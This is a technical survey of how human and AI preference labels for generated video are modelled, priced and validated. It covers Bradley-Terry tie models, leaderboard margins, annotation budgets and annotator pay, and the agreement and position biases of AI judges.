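A's chance of winning depends only on its score minus B's. It is 50% when the difference is 0, 73% when it is 1 and 88% when it is 2. Training a reward model means minimizing $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the preferred clip's score and $r_l$ is the rejected clip's. A pair that the model ranks wrongly therefore changes the model more than a pair it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

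The model also assumes that odds multiply. If A beats B by two to one and B beats C by three to one, A should beat C by six to one, or 86% of the time. The model can't represent a group of voters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Adding ties

The same formula follows from a simple picture of an annotator. The annotator perceives the difference $r_A-r_B$ plus some random error, which follows a logistic distribution, and picks A if the result is positive. In 1967 the statisticians Rao and Kupper added a zone around zero in which the annotator calls a tie. If the zone extends $\ln\theta$ in each direction, with $\theta > 1$, A wins only when the perceived difference exceeds $\ln\theta$:

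$$P(A) = \sigma(r_A-r_B-\ln\theta) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B}}$$

$$P(B) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{\theta e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

Subtracting both from 1 gives the probability of a tie:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\theta^2-1)e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}{(e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B})(\theta e^{r_A}+e^{r_B})}$$

If $\theta = 1$, the zone disappears and this becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

Take $r_A = 1$, $r_B = 0$ and $\theta = 5$, the value that Liu and colleagues and *Reward Lightning* chose. Then

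- A wins with probability 2.718 / (2.718 + 5) = 0.35
- B wins with probability 1 / (13.59 + 1) = 0.07
- they tie with probability (24 × 2.718) / (7.718 × 14.59) = 0.58

These three probabilities add up to 1. Liu and colleagues' paper misprints the denominator for A as $e^{r_B}+\theta e^{r_A}$. With that denominator, A's probability would be only 0.19 and the total would be 0.83. A's probability could also never exceed 0.2, however good the clip. Zhang and colleagues print the correct version.

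With $\theta = 5$, two equally good clips tie two thirds of the time, and a tie remains the most likely answer until one clip's score is about 1.5 higher than the other's. Liu and colleagues chose $\theta$ by trial and error, and Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the votes, along with the generators' scores. The right value depends on how readily annotators call ties, which depends on their instructions.

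The table shows the results of Liu and colleagues' comparison as the percentage of pairs on which the reward model matched people's preferences. The first four rows are for VideoGen-RewardBench.

| | Ordinary model, ties excluded | Model with ties, ties excluded | Ordinary model, ties counted | Model with ties, ties counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 72.6 | 73.4 | 61.2 | 61.5 |
| Visual quality | 77.1 | 76.3 | 52.3 | 60.5 |
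| Motion quality | 73.5 | 72.4 | 59.4 | 64.6 |
| Text alignment | 71.6 | 72.1 | 53.1 | 53.6 |
| GenAI-Bench, overall | 71.2 | 70.9 | 47.7 | 48.3 |

The model with ties did better than the ordinary model on visual quality and motion when ties were counted, but about one point worse on pairs with a winner. It kept the scores of most tied clips close together, while the ordinary model often gave them very different scores. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

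*Reward Lightning* reports a similar comparison, though its column headings seem to be swapped. If they are switched back to match its main results, accuracy with ties counted rose from 71.9% to 72.2% on VideoGen-RewardBench and from 56.4% to 59.9% on GenAI-Bench. Modelling ties therefore seems worthwhile when a reward model must judge separate dimensions or recognize close pairs, but less important for judging newer clips overall.

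### Why win rates mislead

Researchers can rank generators by fitting the same model with one strength per generator instead of one score per clip. A win rate is simpler, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it depends on which opponents a generator is compared with.

Suppose generator P beats a strong opponent 40% of the time and a weak one 80% of the time. Generator Q does better against both, at 45% and 83%. If P is compared with the strong opponent 20 times and the weak one 80 times, and Q the reverse, P wins 72% of its comparisons and Q only 53%. The Bradley-Terry model ranks Q higher because it accounts for the opponents' strength.

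*WorldJen* fits the strengths by starting with a guess for each generator and repeatedly applying

$$p_i \leftarrow \frac{W_i}{\sum_{j\neq i} \frac{n_{ij}}{p_i+p_j}}$$

where $W_i$ is generator $i$'s number of wins and $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$. The values stop changing when the model predicts exactly as many wins for each generator as it actually had. Not every pair of generators needs to meet, but the comparisons must link them all. A generator that never loses has no finite score.

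This differs from Elo, the chess rating system, which moves points from loser to winner after each result. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (2024) that scores updated this way don't settle on the true value, while scores fitted to all the votes at once do, if a true value exists. The LMArena code that produces Arena's rankings can fit a Bradley-Terry model to a whole set of votes.

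### Reading scores and margins

*WorldJen* converts strengths into scores on a familiar scale:

$$\text{score}_i = 1500 + 400\log_{10}\frac{p_i}{\bar{p}}$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the geometric mean of the strengths. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. The 1500 is arbitrary, so scores from different rankings aren't comparable.

In the human ranking, Veo 3.1 Fast scored 1614, Kling 2.6 Pro 1572 and the last-placed Wan 2.1 1.3B 1355. The formula gives Veo a 56% chance of beating Kling and an 82% chance of beating Wan. Wan would therefore win almost one vote in five against Veo, although *WorldJen* describes the gap between first and last as near-universal consensus.

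The researchers bootstrapped the votes and got margins of about ±20 points for the human scores. Of the three generators in the middle, the highest and lowest have intervals that don't overlap (1500–1538 and 1443–1482), though the researchers treat all three as tied because of overlapping intervals. Treating them as tied may still be sensible, because the margins are probably too narrow. Resampling single votes ignores the fact that they all come from the same seven people and 50 prompts. For a separate ranking by an AI judge, the researchers resampled whole prompts and got margins of around ±65. The two sets of margins were calculated differently, so they don't show that the human ranking is more precise.

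Arena gives each generator a raw rank, which is its place by score, and a rank spread, which is the range of places it could occupy given all the generators' margins of error. LMArena announced this format in November 2025. In the May 2026 video ranking, the third-placed generator scored 1372 ± 11, an interval of 1361 to 1383. The top two generators' intervals lie entirely above that range, and the ninth-placed generator's interval ends just below it, at 1360. The third-placed generator's rank spread is therefore third to eighth.

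First place can be just as uncertain. In Arena's March ranking, the leader's plausible rank ranged from first to sixth. By May a different generator led with a score of 1457 ± 9, clearly ahead of the second at 1435 ± 9. But with a 22-point lead on this scale, a generator would be expected to win only about 53% of votes between the two, so viewers may see little difference between generators that are clearly separated in the ranking.

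More votes usually narrow the margins, but the number of votes doesn't reliably indicate how wide a margin is. In Arena's May ranking, a generator with 6,266 votes had a margin of ±9, while one with 39,325 had ±11. The margins also don't account for changes in who votes or what they ask for. More votes from the same visitors would measure those visitors' preferences more precisely, but wouldn't correct for any tendency to overlook brief faults.

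## What a labelled preference costs

Extra annotators, hidden test pairs and reviewers can all make labels more reliable, but they all cost money. Generating the clips also costs money, and at current prices, generating two short clips can cost more than paying people to judge them.

### The parts of the sum

If three annotators each spend 45 seconds on a pair and earn 15 dollars an hour, one judgement costs 18.75 cents and all three cost about 56 cents. If the pair consists of two new 5-second clips at 10 cents a second, generating them costs 1 dollar, almost twice as much as the labour.

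A real project has other expenses too. The cost of each pair that ends up in the dataset is

$$C = \frac{1}{1-x}\left(kLg + \frac{ntw(1+f)}{1-h} + dr\right) + \frac{T}{N}$$

- Clips: the project generates $k$ clips per pair, each $L$ seconds long, at a price of $g$ per second.
- Labour: $n$ annotators each take $t$ hours over a pair at hourly pay $w$. The platform that recruits them adds a fee, $f$, as a share of their pay. A share $h$ of their tasks are hidden tests, which produce no new label.
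- Adjudication: a share $d$ of the pairs goes to a reviewer, who costs $r$ per pair.
- Discards: researchers throw away a share $x$ of the pairs.
- Training: practice rounds cost $T$ in total, spread over the $N$ pairs that remain.

Discards can affect the cost of each usable pair more than anything else, because researchers pay as much for a pair they throw away as for one they keep. Wu, Kag and colleagues had about 10,000 of their 30,000 ordinary pairs left after removing ties. At that rate, each remaining pair costs about three times as much as it would without discards.

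### What the clips cost

Sora 2 cost ten cents per second of video, according to OpenAI's documentation, *Sora 2*. The company shut down the generator on 24 September 2026. The table lists current prices for 720p video from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

| Generator | Cents per second | Two 5-second clips |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1, with sound | 40 | 4.00 dollars |
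| Veo 3.1, silent | 20 | 2.00 dollars |
| Veo 3.1 Fast, with sound | 10 | 1.00 dollar |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, with sound | 7 | 0.70 dollars |
| Veo 3.1 Lite, with sound | 5 | 0.50 dollars |
| Veo 3.1 Lite, silent | 3 | 0.30 dollars |

Google Cloud charges for Omni video by the token, the small unit in which AI models process data, at 12 dollars per million. A second of 720p video takes 5,792 tokens and so costs 6.95 cents. The same second costs 2.3 cents at 360p and 20.9 cents in 4K. Google charges about 10 cents a second at 720p for the earlier Gemini Omni Flash, so the original assumption was reasonable but is now somewhat high for this line of models.

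With Omni 1.2 Flash, the clips in the example cost 70 cents instead of 1 dollar, and the pair costs 1.26 dollars including labour. The clips still cost more than the labour, but they would cost less than the labour with Veo 3.1 Lite. A team can use a cheap generator if it only needs training pairs, but to rank Veo 3.1 it has to pay for clips from that model. Researchers who run an open model on their own computers pay for hardware and electricity instead.

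Using each clip in more than one pair also lowers the cost of clips per pair. Four clips of the same prompt make six pairs, so each pair needs two thirds of a clip, which costs 23 cents at Omni's price. Liu and colleagues made 182,000 pairs from 108,000 clips. At the rates assumed here, three judgements on every pair would cost about 102,000 dollars, while the clips would cost about 38,000 dollars if each lasted 5 seconds. Labour is therefore likely to be the larger expense in a big collection that reuses its clips.

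### A worked budget

The budget below is for 10,000 finished pairs, with two new clips for each. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) hired people through the recruitment site Prolific to label hostile comments on TikTok. They paid 77.92 pounds in fees on 234 pounds of wages, and the budget uses the same rate for its platform fee. The other figures are assumptions.

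| Part | Assumption | Cents per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Clips | Two of 5 seconds, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 69.5 |
| Annotators' pay | Three people, 45 seconds each, 15 dollars an hour | 56.3 |
| Platform fee | A third of the pay | 18.8 |
| Hidden tests | 5% of tasks | 3.9 |
| Adjudication | 40% of pairs, 90 seconds each, 20 dollars an hour | 20.0 |
| Discards | 20% of pairs | 42.1 |
| Practice | 30 people, four hours each, including the fee | 24.0 |
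| Total | | 234.6 |

The project costs about 23,500 dollars, or 2.35 dollars per pair. Annotators earn 56 cents for judging a pair, less than a quarter of the total, so an estimate based only on their wages would be far too low. The budget doesn't include the researchers' time.

### Longer clips and more dimensions

If annotators watch each clip one and a half times on average and need 10 seconds to decide on each dimension, comparing two 5-second clips on three dimensions takes 15 seconds of watching and 30 seconds of deciding, which adds up to the 45 seconds. The table applies the same rule to other cases. Its costs include only the clips from Omni 1.2 Flash and the pay of three annotators.

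| Clip length | Dimensions | Seconds per judgement | Clips, dollars | Labour, dollars | Total, dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1 | 25 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 1.01 |
| 5 seconds | 3 | 45 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 1.26 |
| 5 seconds | 6 | 75 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 1.63 |
| 10 seconds | 3 | 60 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 2.14 |
| 15 seconds | 3 | 75 | 2.09 | 0.94 | 3.02 |
| 15 seconds | 6 | 105 | 2.09 | 1.31 | 3.40 |

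Tripling the length of the clips multiplies the cost by 2.4, mostly because the clips themselves cost more. Doubling the number of dimensions adds only 30%, so asking a few more questions about an expensive clip is fairly cheap. Very long questionnaires add more to the cost. Even at 3 seconds per answer, the 72 answers that Tong and colleagues requested would take 3.6 minutes and cost 90 cents per annotator.

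### What researchers report paying

Papers on generated video rarely state what their labels cost. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues found that many papers leave out annotators' pay, and often also their number and where they came from.

Zhang and colleagues paid their Mechanical Turk workers 5 cents per task. The workers completed about 10,000 tasks, which matches five judgements on each of the 2,000 pairs, so one task was apparently one pair with all six questions. That comes to 25 cents per pair, less than 1 cent per answer, and about 500 dollars in total, excluding any fee to Amazon.

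At 5 cents per task, a worker who spent 45 seconds on each task would have earned 4 dollars an hour. Hakimi and colleagues paid 9 pounds (about 12 dollars) an hour, which Prolific describes as a good rate. To earn that much at 5 cents per task, a worker would have had to watch two clips and answer six questions every 15 seconds.

Hakimi and colleagues published a full budget for labelling text. They spent 416 dollars on 5,000 comments, or 8.3 cents per comment. Several people labelled some of the comments, so each judgement cost about 5 cents, including the fee. The wages covered 26 hours of work and about 8,150 judgements, or 11 seconds per judgement. Annotators can read a short comment in a few seconds, but they need at least 10 seconds to watch two 5-second clips in turn. Prices from text projects are therefore likely to be too low for video.

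Labelling companies can collect preferences quickly. Rapidata (2025) collected about 74,000 answers from about 23,000 people in roughly half an hour for a comparison of Google's Veo 3.1 with other generators. The dataset has 1,643 pairs and three questions, so each question about a pair received about 15 answers. At 10 seconds per answer, one person would need about 205 hours to do the same work. The company's description of the dataset doesn't include the price.

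### The price of an AI label

Providers of vision-language models charge for input and output tokens. According to Google's *Media resolution*, a Gemini 3 model uses 70 tokens per video frame at low or medium resolution and 280 at high resolution. Google recommends high resolution only for reading text or seeing small details.

If a model samples one frame per second, two 5-second clips take 700 tokens. Suppose the prompt and guidelines add 1,300 tokens, and the model generates 1,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. At Gemini 3.1 Pro's prices of $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, the label costs 1.6 cents. The video accounts for less than a tenth of that.

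But sampling one frame per second often misses brief faults. At 24 frames per second, a sixth finger that lasts five frames would appear in the sample only about 21% of the time. Showing the model all 240 frames at high resolution takes 67,200 tokens. The table compares the two settings, using Google Cloud's standard prices for December 2026 and assuming that Gemini 4 Argon uses as many tokens as Gemini 3.

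| Model | One frame per second, low resolution | Every frame, high resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.3 cents | 2.3 cents |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 cents | 14.9 cents |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.8 cents | 29.4 cents |

One human judgement costs 18.75 cents at the assumed pay. Gemini 3.1 Pro costs less than a tenth of that at one frame per second, but Argon costs more than a person if it processes every frame closely. Google halves these prices for jobs that can wait, which would bring Argon down to 14.7 cents. Google also offers a cheaper mode that processes only selected moments closely, cutting video tokens by up to 88%, according to PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens*.

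Checks and longer reasoning raise the price. For text, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, asked their AI labeller about each pair in both orders, because the order could affect its choice. They still estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Asking about each pair twice would double the price per label for video. In the study by Hakimi and colleagues, an AI label cost about 0.1 cents, while a comment labelled by people cost 8.3 cents.

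The saving on a whole video pair is much smaller, because Hakimi and colleagues labelled comments that already existed, whereas a new video pair requires generating two clips. Replacing three annotators with one answer from Gemini 3.1 Pro at one frame per second lowers the cost of the example pair from 1.26 dollars to 71 cents, a saving of 43%. If the clips already exist, the saving is 97%. These figures do not measure whether the AI label is as good as the annotators' labels.

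### More annotators or more pairs

A team with a fixed budget can buy several votes on each pair or one vote each on more pairs. Buying several votes makes each label more accurate, as the majority-vote figures in the previous section show, but leaves the reward model with fewer examples to learn from.

A rough rule makes it possible to compare the two. Count each correct label as +1 and each wrong one as −1. If a share $q$ of the labels is correct, their average is $2q-1$, so random mistakes weaken the signal by that factor. The number of examples needed to detect a weaker signal grows with the square of the loss, so $N$ labels are worth roughly

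$$N_{\text{eff}} = N(2q-1)^2$$

perfect ones. The table applies this to a budget of 10,000 dollars, with annotators who are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes. Only annotators' pay and, in the middle columns, two new clips per pair count towards the cost.

| Votes per pair | Pairs with new clips | Worth in perfect labels | Pairs with existing clips | Worth in perfect labels |
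|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,300 | 1,800 | 53,300 | 8,500 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 2,600 | 17,800 | 5,700 |
| 5 | 6,100 | 2,800 | 10,700 | 4,800 |
| 9 | 4,200 | 2,700 | 5,900 | 3,800 |

If the clips already exist, one vote per pair is clearly the best choice. If every pair needs two new clips, five votes are worth about 50% more than one, because the extra votes get more information out of clips that cost 70 cents. Going from three votes to five adds little. The best number of votes also depends on how hard the pairs are. If annotators are right 90% of the time, one vote is slightly better than three even with new clips.

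The rule leaves out some advantages of more pairs, such as a wider range of prompts and faults. It also assumes mistakes are random. For faults that most annotators miss, the money would be better spent on training them or giving them more time.

Test data needs more votes per pair than training data, because a wrong label in a test counts against a model that gave the right answer. Hakimi and colleagues had one person label each of the 3,800 training comments, and three or six people label each of the 1,200 comments set aside for evaluation. The evaluation comments made up less than a quarter of the total but received just over half of the judgements.

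Liu and colleagues asked a third annotator only when the first two disagreed. Doing the same here would cut the average from three votes per pair to 2.42. Choosing which pairs to send to people saves more. Zhang and colleagues did this and reduced the number of pairs per annotator from 2,000 to an average of 1,068.

Another option is to ask more about each pair. Wu, Kag and colleagues labelled 10,000 pairs second by second, which took about as long as collecting single labels for 30,000 pairs but needed 40,000 fewer clips. At Omni's price, 40,000 clips of 5 seconds would cost about 13,900 dollars, though the team used their own generator, so this isn't their actual saving. Detailed labels become more attractive as clips become more expensive.

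### What low pay does to annotators and labels

Paying per task rewards speed. At 5 cents per task, someone who decides in 10 seconds earns $18 an hour, while someone who replays both clips and takes 45 seconds earns $4. The slower annotator is more likely to notice a flaw such as a dog's leg vanishing, but earns less for checking. Hidden tests with obvious answers don't remove the incentive to rush. An hourly wage does, but it also pays people who are slow for other reasons.

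The evidence doesn't show that low pay always produces bad labels. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Mechanical Turk workers agreed with each other more than the trained laboratory annotators did on five of the six questions, but they had their "Master" status on the site to protect. The study didn't compare different rates of pay, so the same workers might have done better with more money and time. High agreement also doesn't prove that the labels are good, because people who rush may all miss the same fault.

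Paying per task can also leave some work unpaid, because annotators may have to read guidelines, take a qualification test and wait for clips to load before they earn anything. Hakimi and colleagues included 20 minutes for the qualification test in their wage bill. If a project refuses to pay for labels that fail its checks, the annotators bear a cost that the formula assigns to the researchers, even when the label failed because a test pair had a debatable answer.

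Collections such as SafeSora, where nearly a quarter of the clips carry a harm tag, put further strain on annotators. An annotator who is paid per task loses income by taking a needed break after a violent clip. Hakimi and colleagues mention psychological harm to workers as a reason, besides price, to consider AI labels.

Researchers can set a fair rate by timing a pilot batch. If a judgement takes 45 seconds, Prolific's rate of about 12 dollars an hour comes to 15 cents per task, three times what Zhang and colleagues paid. Paying that rate for their 10,000 tasks would have added about 1,000 dollars. In the worked budget, raising annotators' pay from 15 to 20 dollars an hour adds 41 cents, or 17%, to the cost of each finished pair. Switching from Omni 1.2 Flash to Veo 3.1 with sound adds 4.13 dollars per pair.

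## AI models as labellers in place of people

An AI labeller compares or scores generated clips in place of a person. It can be a general vision-language model (VLM) that follows written instructions, or a reward model trained for the task. Its labels are usually far cheaper than human ones, but they are only useful if they are good enough to train or rank generators. In tests since 2024, AI labellers have agreed with people between about 50% and 92% of the time. Much of that range comes from how researchers designed the tests.

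### How a model labels a pair

Wu, Kag and colleagues published their full procedure for using o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to compare one-second segments of guided pairs, in which both clips show nearly the same movement.

1. Software takes eight still frames per second from each clip. The model receives these images, not the video itself.
2. Written instructions ask which clip has fewer faults and give examples, such as extra fingers, changing faces and objects that suddenly disappear. Slight motion blur doesn't count.
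3. The model answers "first", "second" or "tie" and adds a short explanation. The instructions tell it to choose "tie" unless one clip is clearly better.
4. The software asks again with the clips in reverse order. If both answers favour the same clip, that clip wins. Otherwise the stored label is a tie.

A 5-second pair has five segments, so labelling it takes ten requests. Asking in both orders raised accuracy on segments by about 10%.

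A model can also score each clip separately, and the clip with the higher score wins. Wang and colleagues ask a yes/no question about one aspect, such as whether the movement looks natural. They don't use the answer itself, but the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer:

$$S = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

If "yes" has a probability of 60% and "no" 20%, the clip scores 0.75. Asking a model to write a score from 0 to 100 worked much worse. Accuracy also generally fell when the researchers left out the description of what to look for.

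### Checking details before scoring

In *FIRM-Video*, AI models answer many small questions before a clip gets a score. For text alignment, a language model turns the prompt into yes/no questions and rates the importance of each from 1 to 5. A VLM then answers them from the clip's frames, and anything it can't verify counts as "no". If $m_i$ is the importance of question $i$ and $z_i$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the score is

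$$s = \frac{\sum_i m_i z_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

For the invented beach prompt, the questions might be whether there is a brown dog (importance 5), whether it runs (4), whether it is on a beach (4), whether the sun is setting (3) and whether the dog shakes itself (4). Clip A, in which the dog only trots, gets 12 of 20 points, or 0.6. Clip B gets the full score of 1, because its vanishing leg is scored under another dimension.

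Checking physical plausibility takes an extra step, since a prompt doesn't list everything that might go wrong. One model lists the objects and actions in the clip without seeing the prompt, and another writes questions about them. The second model sees the prompt, so that a flying dragon doesn't count as a fault if the user asked for one.

The researchers compared the results with scores that experts had given 250 clips, from 1 to 5, on three dimensions. The checklist procedure was off by 0.73 points on average, compared with 1.08 for GPT-5 and 1.16 for Gemini 3.1 Pro when those models scored clips directly. It helped most with physical plausibility, where its average error was 0.80 and GPT-5's was 1.66. On text alignment, GPT-5 did slightly better when scoring directly.

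Running several models on every clip is expensive, so the researchers used the procedure once to produce 88,044 labels and trained a small model on them. Training reduced the small model's average error from 1.33 to 0.78. The model did less well at choosing between clips, and two versions of it scored 27.8 and 31.1 on overall preference in the collection by Tong and colleagues, compared with 33.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

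### What the main tests found

In an early test, published in 2024 as *Boosting Text-to-Video Generative Model with MLLMs Feedback*, Wu, Huang and colleagues had several models label part of TVGE, a set of human judgements of how well videos match their prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4V did best, matching 69.65% of the human labels. The researchers called it reliable because earlier studies had found about 70% agreement between qualified annotators. But the two figures don't come from the same clips, so they don't show that GPT-4V did as well as a person would have on TVGE.

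The researchers then had GPT-4V score 54,000 clips and turned the scores into a dataset of 135,000 preferences called VideoPrefer. A reward model trained on VideoPrefer matched people's choices on 66.4% of pairs, averaged over three human datasets. The same model trained on human labels reached 65.8%, even though those labels came from the same datasets as the tests. Training on both kinds gave 67.5%. VideoPrefer's greater variety may explain part of its success, since it covered about 14,000 prompts, compared with roughly 2,500 in the human sets.

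A year later, models still did badly on a harder test. Wang and colleagues offered four answers: the first clip is better, the second is better, both are good, or both are bad. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the human answer 54.6% of the time, compared with 88.0% for people and 25% for guessing. The researchers had kept only pairs they could judge confidently, so unclear pairs can't explain this gap.

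Wu, Kag and colleagues found that clip length made a large difference. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each labeller matched human labels, excluding pairs that people had called ties.

| Labeller | One-second segments | Whole 5-second clips |
|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 61.2 | 51.2 |
| VideoReward | 71.9 | 59.7 |
| VisionReward | 72.5 | 62.1 |
| o3, shown the whole clip | – | 53.5 |
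| o3, shown one segment at a time | 70.0 | 70.6 |

When comparing whole clips, o3 did little better than guessing. It had no training for the task, but it beat the specialised reward models when it compared the clips one second at a time and the researchers took a majority vote. This method only works for guided pairs, because clips made independently have no matching seconds to compare.

The researchers also trained a generator on each set of labels. VisionReward then scored the generator's clips on VideoJAM-bench, where higher is better.

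| Source of labels | Pairs | Text alignment | Visual quality | Temporal consistency | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, whole clips | 55,000 | 0.759 | 0.284 | 0.506 | 0.621 |
| VisionReward, whole clips | 55,000 | 0.785 | 0.347 | 0.521 | 0.622 |
| o3, segments | 55,000 | 0.842 | 0.368 | 0.598 | 0.672 |
| People, segments | 10,000 | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |
| People, segments | 20,000 | 0.882 | 0.395 | 0.654 | 0.682 |

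Training the generator on o3's segment labels worked nearly as well as training it on human ones, but took 5.5 times as many pairs. With twice as many human labels, the generator did better on all four scores than it did with o3's, while still using less than half as many pairs. The generator also did better with o3's segment labels than with VisionReward's, although the test should, if anything, have favoured VisionReward's.

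Some tests from 2026 found much higher agreement. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *VideoGen-Agent*, trained an AI agent that uses tools such as image search to help a video generator. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the clips in 600 pairs and, when two scores were equal, had to choose between the clips after viewing both. It matched the majority of three human raters on 92% of the pairs. The rate was 100% for showing several named characters correctly and for putting events in the right order, but 72% for specialised actions, such as a particular tai chi move. The raters may also have made mistakes on those actions, since judging such a move requires knowing it.

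*Loupe* (2026), a November paper on a similar agent, used five raters and 300 pairs, with no tie option. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the raters' majority choice on 87.7% of pairs for overall quality, 90.0% for visual correctness and 80.3% for aesthetics. The lower figure for aesthetics is consistent with people differing more in taste than in their ability to spot mistakes.

### The highest match rate a labeller can reach

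People often disagree with each other, which limits how well any labeller can match them. Suppose two annotators each pick the better clip with probability $p$ and make independent mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement $A$ is

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

If two equally accurate annotators make independent errors and agree on 70% of pairs, each is right on about 82% of them. A perfect AI labeller would therefore match one annotator on only about 82% of pairs, because the annotator is wrong on the rest. The majority vote of several annotators is more accurate, so the same labeller would match it more often.

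| AI labeller picks the better clip | Matches one annotator | Matches majority of three | Matches majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% of the time, like one person | 70% | 76% | 79% |
| 90% of the time | 75% | 83% | 86% |
| Always | 82% | 91% | 95% |

So a labeller exactly as good as one annotator could score 70% or 79%, depending only on how many people judged each pair. Li and colleagues' 92% is slightly above the 91% that a perfect labeller would score against three raters who agree with each other 70% of the time. Their raters must therefore have agreed more often than that, or made some of the same mistakes as Gemini.

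In *VBVR-Pro*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare AI answers with individual human votes instead of the majority vote. They had video generators solve visual puzzles, such as mazes, and collected ten human judgements on each pair of clips. If the votes split seven to three, a labeller scores 0.7 for picking the majority's choice and 0.3 for picking the other clip. Per-vote agreement is the average score over all pairs.

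The researchers put the human ceiling for this measure at 0.77. GPT-5.5 reached 0.54 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.52. A program that checks colours, positions and paths against each puzzle's rules reached just over 0.60. These scores are far below 92% partly because they measure agreement with individual votes rather than with the majority. If people split seven to three on every pair, a labeller that matched the majority on 92% of pairs would have a per-vote agreement of only 0.67. The puzzles also require exact counts and positions, which may be harder for a VLM than recognising a character.

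### How ties and pair selection change the result

How researchers treat ties can change a result by several points. On the pairs in *WorldReasonBench*, GPT-5.4 matched people 71.4% of the time without ties and 63.0% with them. The difference was larger in the study by Wang and colleagues. GPT-4o scored 50.2% when it had to choose among four answers, where guessing would have given about 25%. It scored 75.7% when it rated each clip separately and the researchers gave partial credit on pairs that people had called equally good or bad, where guessing would have given about 49%.

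The difference in quality between the clips affects accuracy even more. In *WorldReasonBench*, an AI judge was right on 89.1% of pairs when the average human scores were more than 1.5 points apart, but on 47.5% when they were at most half a point apart. A test's result can therefore fall almost anywhere between these two figures, depending on its mix of easy and hard pairs.

Researchers may also remove hard pairs before testing an AI judge. *VGI-Bench* (2026) drops pairs on which its two annotators contradict each other and pairs that would create a circle of preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). More than 1,100 pairs with clearer answers remain. The agreement rate then shows how well the AI judge does where people agree, but it is weak evidence of how well the judge does on close calls.

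Some papers report a correlation instead of a match rate. In *From Scores to Samples* (2026), a VLM used 24 frames from each clip to estimate how much better one clip was than the other. Its estimates correlated at 0.595 with the average preferences of 42 raters. Averages over that many raters should be fairly steady, but the test had only 20 pairs, so by the standard formula the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

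### Which clip comes first

Many models favour the clip they see first. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare videos edited by people with videos edited by AI. The human edit won 55.6% of the time when it came first, but only 20.2% when it came second. If a study used only one order, that choice could determine whether people or AI appeared to edit better.

Asking the model the same question repeatedly doesn't remove this order bias, because its answers are highly consistent when the order stays the same. *MEDit-Bench* took the majority of three answers, always with the human edit first, and found that the model agreed only weakly with people. The fixed order may partly explain the weak agreement.

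The same bias affects judges of still images. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026), five models compared 729 pairs of images. When the image that people preferred came first, one model picked it 86.6% of the time. When it came second, the model picked it 45.1% of the time, so its choice must have changed with the order on at least 41.5% of the pairs. Combining its preferences from both orders raised its accuracy from 65.8% to 70.1%. Four of the models gained between 2 and 6 points this way, and the model with the smallest bias did not improve.

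Wu, Kag and colleagues label a pair as a tie if swapping the order of the two videos changes the winner. This avoids many bad labels, but more than 40% of pairs would become ties with a judge as biased as that image model. Training can reduce this bias. When the order was swapped, *AesRM*, a reward model for the beauty of video, changed its choice on fewer than 20% of pairs, and on about 10% in GenAI-Bench.

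A model's scores can vary even when the request is the same. When Xu, Wang and colleagues had six VLMs score the same videos again, with the randomness setting at zero, between 55% and 93% of the scores changed. The largest changes ranged from 0.09 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to change which of two similar clips scores higher.

### Missed faults and motion

A model that sees only widely spaced frames can miss a brief fault. If it receives eight evenly spaced frames from a 5-second clip that runs at 24 frames per second, a sixth finger that lasts five frames has a one-in-three chance of appearing in the sample. Sampling eight frames per second would always include it.

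Even then, the model may not recognise the fault. In the four-answer test by Wang and colleagues, the best model matched people's judgements of body structure 44.4% of the time, while human annotators reached 88.0%. On natural movement, the best model reached 38.5% and people 78.7%. The gap was much smaller on whether things looked as the prompt described, where the best model reached 78.6% and people 92.0%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are a better guide to which judgements are hard for AI than to how well current models perform.

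Newer models can still miss decisive errors. Xu, Wang and colleagues describe a colour-mixing puzzle in which the generated ball was the wrong colour, yet three leading VLMs scored the video at 0.80 or higher. Their rule-based program gave it 0.40. The VLMs also marked down a correctly completed pattern, scoring it between 0.24 and 0.80.

Sampling only some of a clip's frames can also distort a ranking of generators. In *WorldReasonBench*, people ranked Seedance 2.0 first and two versions of Sora 2 (with 8- and 12-second clips) fifth and sixth. An AI judge that saw eight frames per clip ranked the Sora versions first and second. The researchers think it counted the larger number of events in the longer clips as better reasoning. It also failed to detect Seedance's smoother motion, which is hard to see in widely spaced frames.

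Giving an AI judge more frames may not make it agree with people more often. Excluding ties, Qwen3.5-27B matched people on 73.1% of the pairs with about ten frames per clip and on 72.3% with four frames per second. A ranking of generators based on answers to specific questions about each clip was closer to the human ranking (correlation 0.955) than one based on the AI judge's direct comparisons (0.804).

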